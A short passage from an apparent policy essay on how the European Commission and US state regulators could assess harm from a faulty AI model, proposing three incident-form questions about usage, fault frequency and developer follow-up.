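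The European Commission is best placed to act on a three-factor assessment, because it can demand information, test the model and restrict its sale. It would still need evidence of harm from hospitals and national authorities. A US state could get much closer to making such an assessment by adding three questions to its incident form: how many people used the affected version, how often the fault occurred in a random sample of their sessions, and what the developer did to find out whether anyone was hurt. Developers could answer the first from their existing records. Answering the second and third would take work that the FDA already expects of a company with a backlog of complaints.
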